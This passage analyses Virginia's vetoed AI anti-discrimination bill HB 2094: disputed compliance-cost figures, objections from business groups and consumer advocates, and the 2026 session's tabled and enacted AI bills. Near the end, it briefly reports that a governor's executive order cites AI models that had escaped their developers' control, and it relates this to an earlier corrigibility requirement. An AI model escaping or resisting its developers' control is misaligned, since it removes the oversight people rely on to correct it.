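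The exemptions did little to fill this gap. They covered particular industries, such as banking, insurance and health care, and many of the companies that benefited were large and already had compliance staff. HB 2094 also dropped HB 747's language about fitting a risk management program to the deployer's size.

The right to cure helped a little, because the Attorney General had to consider a company's size before offering it. But it only gave companies a chance to avoid a penalty and did not reduce the cost of complying.

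HB 2094 would have saved some work by keeping HB 747's rules against duplicate assessments. Jai Jaisimha, a co-founder of the Transparency Coalition, praised the bill in *Victory in Virginia* for accepting assessments made under other jurisdictions' laws. That would have helped companies that also operated in Colorado, but not a landlord whose only properties were ten apartments in Roanoke.

That landlord might have avoided the bill, though. If she used tenant-screening software but read each application and made her own decision, the software probably would not have counted as high-risk. That is practical for a business with a dozen applicants but much harder for one with thousands. The U.S. Chamber reported in its letter that 98% of small businesses used tools that were in some way AI-enabled, but that figure is a poor guide to how many the bill would have covered. Most such tools don't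 decide who gets a job or an apartment, and HB 2094 excluded many everyday ones, such as spam filters.

CSIS also worried about smaller deployers, and gave the example of a public school trying to implement the 50-page ISO standard. The bill would not have covered a public school, because it did not apply to governments or their subdivisions, but a small private school could have faced the same problem.

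### Jobs, investment and the $30 million estimate

Youngkin wrote that HB 2094 would harm job creation and new investment and risk "turning back the clock" on Virginia's economic growth. He cited the state's recent record, noting that in August 2024 it reached its goal of helping to launch 10,000 startups, but he did not estimate what the bill would cost.

Several commentators put a figure on the compliance costs. Ogletree Deakins wrote that unnamed "industry analysts" had estimated nearly $30 million for AI developers. The law firm Jackson Lewis repeated the figure in National Law Review's *Virginia's Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025), also without naming a source. The article gives the figure in the middle of its summary of Youngkin's message, so a reader could easily think, wrongly, that it came from the governor.

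The closest estimate with a named source is almost ten times as large. Kovacevich wrote that a Chamber of Progress analysis, which CIO Dive dated to February 2025, had put the cost to "Virginia's AI stakeholders" at $290 million. The $30 million figure could come from a misplaced decimal point or from a narrower estimate that counted only developers. Neither law firm gave enough detail to tell which.

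The larger number, $290 million, is not much easier to evaluate. Kovacevich did not explain the method in his article, or say how many companies the analysis covered, what each would spend, or whether the total was for one year or several. He also valued Virginia's whole AI sector at $1.71 billion. The estimated cost would be about 17% of that, which is surprisingly high for a bill with so many exemptions, although some of the cost would have fallen on deployers in other industries.

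In January, the Virginia Institute for Public Policy (2025), which opposed the bill, gave a third estimate of $10,000 to $500,000 a year for a small business and possibly over $10 million for a large corporation. At that rate, three large corporations alone could spend $30 million. The estimate was for an earlier draft, before lawmakers cut back companies' duties.

The only official cost estimate, the Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025), put state enforcement at $425,475 a year for three staff, starting in the fiscal year after July 1, 2026. It did not estimate what companies would spend.

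Nobody had shown publicly how much the bill would cost businesses, but it would have cost them something. The R Street Institute's *Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094* argued that probably only the largest technology companies could afford to comply, and Kovacevich warned that the bill would help giants such as Google and Nvidia against startups. This concern is plausible for any rule with fixed costs, such as hiring a lawyer to write a policy.

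The claim that the bill would drive AI development out of Virginia is less convincing. HB 2094 applied to developers whose high-risk systems reached deployers or consumers in Virginia, wherever they were based. A startup that moved from Arlington to Maryland would still have had to comply if it kept selling to Virginia employers, while one that stayed in Arlington but sold only to customers in other states would have had no developer duties. The cost of complying might have led some companies to stop selling high-risk systems in Virginia, but developers would have had little reason to relocate.

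National politics may also have influenced the veto. President Trump had signed an order in January 2025 to remove barriers to AI development, and Davis Polk saw similar reasoning in Youngkin's decision. Youngkin's warning about "stifling the AI industry as it is taking off" closely resembled a line from Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris the month before. But the day he vetoed HB 2094, Youngkin signed another of Maldonado's AI bills, HB 2124, on the use of synthetic media for defamation and fraud, according to the Transparency Coalition.

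### Critics who thought the bill was too weak

Some consumer advocates also opposed HB 2094. EPIC (2025), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wrote to Virginia's senators on February 16 with the Consumer Federation of America. They supported the bill's goal but asked senators to vote against it unless they amended it. Among other changes, they wanted the bill to:

- prohibit AI tools that discriminate, instead of requiring reasonable care;
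- remove the presumptions that protected companies;
- tighten the definitions of "high-risk" and "substantial factor";
- cover workers;
- let people sue.

They also objected to two less obvious provisions, both of which remained in the enrolled text. A company could refuse an appeal that was "not in the best interest of the consumer", and the bill's only example was a delay that might endanger someone's life or safety. A company could also withhold trade secrets from the Attorney General, the only official who could enforce the law, as long as it said so. If a vendor treated its model's design as a trade secret, the Attorney General might have struggled to prove how the system discriminated.

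A supporter writing in Cardinal News (2025) called the bill "thoughtful and narrow in order to protect the highest-risk uses" of AI. But its many exemptions are hard to defend on those grounds. Hiring is one of the highest-risk uses, yet the telehealth exemption could have covered a hospital's hiring software.

After the veto, Maldonado said that she was disappointed and that the bill "would have ensured that artificial intelligence could not be used to discriminate" in areas such as housing, health care and education. This overstated the bill's effect. HB 2094 required reasonable care against foreseeable discrimination, which would probably have prevented some cases but could not have guaranteed that none occurred.

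EPIC welcomed the veto. In *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025), EPIC law fellow Kara Williams warned other states not to "repeat Virginia's mistakes" by exempting the systems a law is meant to regulate. Andrews reports in *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill* that Jaisimha, by contrast, considered the bill's transparency rules a good foundation for later laws.

For Virginians, the bill was probably better than nothing. It left their existing rights to sue intact, and its presumptions protected companies only when the Attorney General sued under the new act. At least some people would have received notices, explanations and appeals. EPIC's opposition therefore makes most sense as a judgment about what would have happened after the bill passed. Opposing it was reasonable if a weak law would have become the model for other states or made Virginia's lawmakers feel that they had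 dealt with the issue. But if lawmakers would have strengthened the law over time, the veto was a loss for the people EPIC wanted to protect.

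## What lawmakers did after the veto

### Lessons that lawyers drew

Several law firms wrote to clients about what the veto might mean for other states. *Veto of Virginia AI Bill Raises Questions* (Levi and Ridgway, 2025) suggested that AI regulation was becoming a partisan issue, and that state Republicans might be adopting the Trump administration's opposition to regulating new technology, especially when a rule is meant to prevent discrimination. The floor votes on HB 2094 fit this reading, since only one Republican across both chambers supported the bill. But those votes came a month before the veto, so the parties had already divided.

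Levi and Ridgway also reported that unnamed opponents said the required policies and assessments would have produced a lot of documents and little practical effect. The criticism is fair for impact assessments, because companies would have kept them in their own files and the Attorney General might never have asked to see them. It is less fair for the notices and explanations, which would have gone to the people affected.

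Hengesbaugh (2025), who chairs the data and cyber practice at the law firm Baker McKenzie, concluded that comprehensive AI laws are hard for states to pass because lawmakers have not agreed on how to regulate AI. He compared Virginia with three other states. Texas lawmakers had replaced a broad bill with one focused on government use and on discrimination against protected classes. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a bill on the safety of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. Colorado had passed its law but was already planning to revise it. California is the weakest comparison, because its bill was not about decisions such as hiring and lending. Texas is closer, and its lawmakers narrowed their bill, much as Maldonado later did.

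### Colorado after enactment

Colorado offers the closest guide to what might have happened if Youngkin had signed HB 2094. Steptoe (2025), another law firm, noted that Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's law in May 2024 with "reservations". Polis objected that it regulated what AI systems produced rather than discriminatory intent, and he singled out its "significant, affirmative reporting requirements". He also worried about a patchwork of state rules, was open to a federal law that would override them, and encouraged legislators to amend the act.

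By early 2025, a state task force had proposed significant revisions to the law and legislators had offered alternatives. Companies' duties under the law were due to begin on February 1, 2026, but lawmakers later postponed that date.

Signing HB 2094 would therefore probably not have ended the argument in Virginia. Its requirements would have taken effect 15 months after the veto, giving opponents a full legislative session to seek changes or a delay. HB 2094 did avoid one of Governor Polis's complaints about Colorado's law, because it did not require companies to report to the Attorney General. The early disputes in Colorado are not evidence of what such a law costs or how much discrimination it prevents, because they took place before anyone had to comply.

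### Maldonado's plan for a narrower bill

Democrats won full control of Virginia's government in the November 2025 elections, with Abigail Spanberger succeeding Youngkin as governor. In an interview that month for Fisher Phillips' *Virginia Lawmaker Reveals Plan to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2025), Maldonado said she would bring back a version of HB 2094 in 2026 limited to health care.

Maldonado's reason was less the veto than federal threats to block state AI laws, which she said had made legislators rethink their approach. She planned to concentrate first on disclosure and transparency, and expected to file about a dozen technology bills, including three on chatbots and one on the use of personal data to train AI.

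She was also cautious about letting individuals sue, which EPIC had wanted. "I think we have to be careful," she said, recalling that Democrats had passed a lot of legislation quickly the last time they had full control, and then lost it. She thought private lawsuits might be appropriate in some areas, such as companion chatbots used by minors.

On audits, Maldonado said she had worked with chambers of commerce and nonprofits on provisions that seemed too onerous. She said too few people knew how to audit an AI system, so the state and industry would have to build that capacity. The January 2025 draft of HB 2094 relied on outside audits, so it would have run into this shortage.

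HB 2094 exempted many health care uses, so a bill limited to health care would have had to regulate some of them. It would also have dropped hiring and housing, the two areas Maldonado had used to explain why Virginia needed a law.

JCOTS also studied AI in health care, which led to seven legislative recommendations, including some on transparency and disclosure (JCOTS, 2025). The commission endorsed all seven in November. Members asked about excluding smaller health systems, a concern similar to the objection that HB 2094 had no exemption for small businesses.

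Two other JCOTS decisions addressed weaknesses in HB 2094 more directly. The bill would have made the Attorney General's office its only enforcer, but a JCOTS study found that the office had no section dedicated to emerging technology. The commission endorsed a budget request for one. The bill also would have given no agency the power to write or revise regulations. The commission chose an "AI Regulatory Roadmap" as its main study for 2026. A General Assembly handout lists the study's questions, including which agencies could test and evaluate rules and how the state could revise them as evidence came in.

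### Hayes's three tests

Despite the change of governor, most of the AI bills filed in 2026 failed or were put off to 2027. Many of them stopped in the House Communications, Technology and Innovation Committee, the same committee that had postponed HB 747 in 2024. Its chair, Delegate Cliff Hayes, a Democrat who also leads JCOTS, gave three tests that an AI bill had to pass, according to VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026):

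- it could not conflict with the Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act, the state's privacy law;
- it could not have a significant effect on the state budget;
- it could not clash with President Trump's executive order on state AI laws.

The first two are ordinary tests for a state legislature. A bill that gave people new rights over their data, for example, might contradict or duplicate the privacy law. The third was unusual because it depended on how federal officials would judge a Virginia law.

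Trump had issued the order in late 2025. It called for a national AI standard and for a task force that could sue states over laws it considered too burdensome. It also directed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withhold some money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The money came from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, which pays to extend internet service.

Virginia's broadband allocation was close to $1.5 billion, and the Commerce Department had approved the state's final proposal in November 2025. The order called for withholding only some of a state's funds, so less than the full amount was at risk. Still, legislators considering an AI bill had to weigh its uncertain benefit against money the state was already expecting.

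HB 2094 would probably have failed the third test. It placed duties on AI developers and deployers in many industries, so it would have been a likely target for an order against burdensome state laws. If Youngkin had signed it, the order would have come about half a year before companies had to comply, and Virginia might have had to choose between defending the law and protecting its broadband money. The second test is harder to apply because Hayes did not say what cost counted as significant.

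Legislators whose bills failed mostly blamed the order. Senator Saddam Azlan Salim said the concern was not AI itself but "a federal government who does not want us to do anything". A spokesperson for Governor Spanberger said her office was working with sponsors to make sure AI bills accounted for federal actions that put the broadband money at risk and fit her goal of making Virginia the top state for business.

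The money was not the only reason. Hayes told VPM News that many of the bills were premature and not technically sound, and that "it's not always the greatest thing to be first". "We're not in the business of passing ideas," he said. "We're passing law." He said his own AI-related bills, including one to limit concert ticket resales, had failed the same tests. Hayes, like every other House Democrat, had voted for HB 2094 a year earlier, so he had no general objection to regulating AI.

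The Senate was more willing to act, though not on everything. It passed a bill similar to Maldonado's on children's use of chatbots, and Salim proposed requiring candidates to disclose AI in campaign ads. Senator Stella Pekarsky, who lost one of her two AI bills over the broadband money, said, "I don't think we can legislate from a position of fear."

### How HB 635 reached 2027

Maldonado's chatbot bill, HB 635, seemed to have a better chance than most. It would have barred children from using chatbots that could encourage or manipulate them to harm themselves or others. Trump's order listed child safety among the subjects that states could still regulate. Even Virginia's AI Task Force, which Youngkin had set up, acknowledged the need to protect children in a January 2026 report that otherwise warned against "onerous regulatory restrictions".

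Before the committee heard the bill, Maldonado questioned whether the order was constitutional and said her bill was probably safe under its exception for child safety. She later pointed out that the White House had warned Republican-led Utah about an AI bill that also dealt with child safety. The exception was therefore less reliable than it looked. She said the House was taking "a practical approach" given the "potential targeting of Virginia". The bill was continued to 2027.

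As with HB 747 two years earlier, continuing the bill sent its subject to JCOTS. Kira Allmann, the commission's chief policy analyst, explained in *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action* (Hendrix, 2026) that the commission received a House bill and a Senate bill on companion chatbots and minors because both had failed. Its task was to find policy options in case the sponsors tried again. Allmann is one of two full-time staff at JCOTS and is responsible for nearly all its research.

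### What failed and what passed in 2026

LegiList's *Artificial Intelligence Bills*, a tracking page, counts 29 AI bills in Virginia's 2026 session. These are some of the main ones:

| Bill | Main purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HB 635 (Maldonado) | Restrict harmful chatbots for children | Continued to 2027 |
| Salim's health insurance bill | Make health insurers disclose AI used in coverage claims | Continued to 2027 |
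| SB 365 (Pekarsky) | Make developers of base AI models give users clear disclosures | Continued to 2027 |
| SB 394 (Pekarsky) and HB 1186 (Rasoul) | Address AI in student instruction | Enacted |
| HB 797 (Hayes) | Study independent verification of AI | Enacted |

None of the bills in VPM News' account of the session would have revived HB 2094's general duties for companies that use AI to make consequential decisions. The health care version Maldonado had planned doesn't appear in that account either. Salim's bill came closest because it dealt with AI in health coverage decisions, but it only required disclosure. A House committee continued it because of the broadband money.

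Like Hayes's committee, a Senate committee was cautious about AI bills. VPAP's *Fostering Access, Innovation, and Responsibility in Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) shows that the Senate committee voted 14 to 0, with one abstention, to continue SB 365 on February 4.

The enacted bills avoided the conflict with the federal government because they put few or no demands on AI companies. Pekarsky's schools bill, as she presented it during the session, required the state Board of Education to write guidance for local school boards' own AI policies. Hayes's bill required a study.

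That study concerned "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that would check whether AI models or applications follow best practices for preventing personal injury and property damage. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) told JCOTS to evaluate whether a state framework for such bodies was feasible. The commission had to consider six matters:

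- the risks from AI used in Virginia;
- whether anyone could measure those risks;
- existing standards for reducing them;
- how people currently test whether safeguards work;
- what other states do;
- what a framework would cost.

If JCOTS recommended a framework, it also had to consider whether the state could license the verifiers and whether VITA or another agency could run the licensing. JCOTS had to report to four legislative committees by November 1, 2026.

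The study addressed the shortage of auditors that Maldonado had described, but for personal injury and property damage. A person who loses an apartment because of a biased screening program has not suffered property damage or, in the usual sense, personal injury, so a verification system limited to those harms would do little for the people HB 2094 was meant to protect.

### JLARC's report and Executive Order 22

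JLARC, the legislature's research and oversight body, was working on a broader study under a resolution dated December 16, 2025 (JLARC, *Artificial Intelligence in the Commonwealth*, 2025). The resolution mostly concerned the state's own use of AI, but it also required staff to review other states' AI laws and identify areas outside government that might need regulation. It listed "perpetuating discrimination and inequality" among AI's risks. The U.S. Chamber had complained that lawmakers passed HB 2094 without analyzing whether Virginia needed it, and the study could provide some of that analysis.

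JLARC presented its findings on October 13, 2026, and the most widely reported ones were about government. Scott (2026), in *JLARC*, reported its finding that the state was "falling short" in preparing to use AI's benefits while guarding against misuse. Mirshahi (2026), in *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns*, described unclear rules and a lack of guidance on assessing risk. These findings complicate the verification study's suggestion that VITA, the state's IT agency, could manage a licensing scheme for private verifiers.

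JLARC called for more expertise both to write AI laws and to oversee the state's systems (Dickens, 2026, *Report calls for more expertise to regulate AI’s use within state government*). The need for expertise in writing laws was the finding most relevant to private companies, and it is easy to see in the undefined terms and conflicting clauses of HB 747 and HB 2094. JCOTS had already voted in December 2025 to support hiring two more full-time staff, which would double its size.

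Spanberger also acted without the legislature. Her *Executive Order 22 (2026)* dealt mostly with data centers, but it also created a "rapid-response" AI task force, supported by a new AI Policy Planning Unit. The order accused the federal government of giving up its authority and letting AI companies rush ahead, and said that without federal leadership, "states must do more to address the risks". This was much bolder than her office's earlier comments about protecting broadband money and keeping Virginia attractive to business.

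The order also gave different reasons for the task force than Maldonado had given for HB 2094. Its reasons included companies' use of personal data without permission, job losses, help for terrorists trying to build biological weapons, and AI models that had escaped their developers' control, but not discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans or housing. The concern about escaped models is closer to HB 747's short-lived requirement that generative AI be corrigible. But a task force can only advise or coordinate, so binding duties for private employers and lenders would still need a statute.

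### Priorities for 2027

By October 2026, lawmakers were preparing to try again to regulate AI, starting with chatbots. They approved priorities for chatbot regulation that focused on child safety, parental controls and mental health risks, according to *Virginia lawmakers hope to change the way we chat with AI bots* (Thompson, 2026). Four days later, on the day of the JLARC report, Hayes said that Virginia would regulate AI in 2027, *Delegate* (Kutner, 2026) reported. Several lawmakers from Southwest Virginia told Dickens that they also expected action in 2027.

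Because 2027 is an odd-numbered year, Hayes's committee will not be able to delay bills by continuing them to the next session, as it did in 2024 and 2026.
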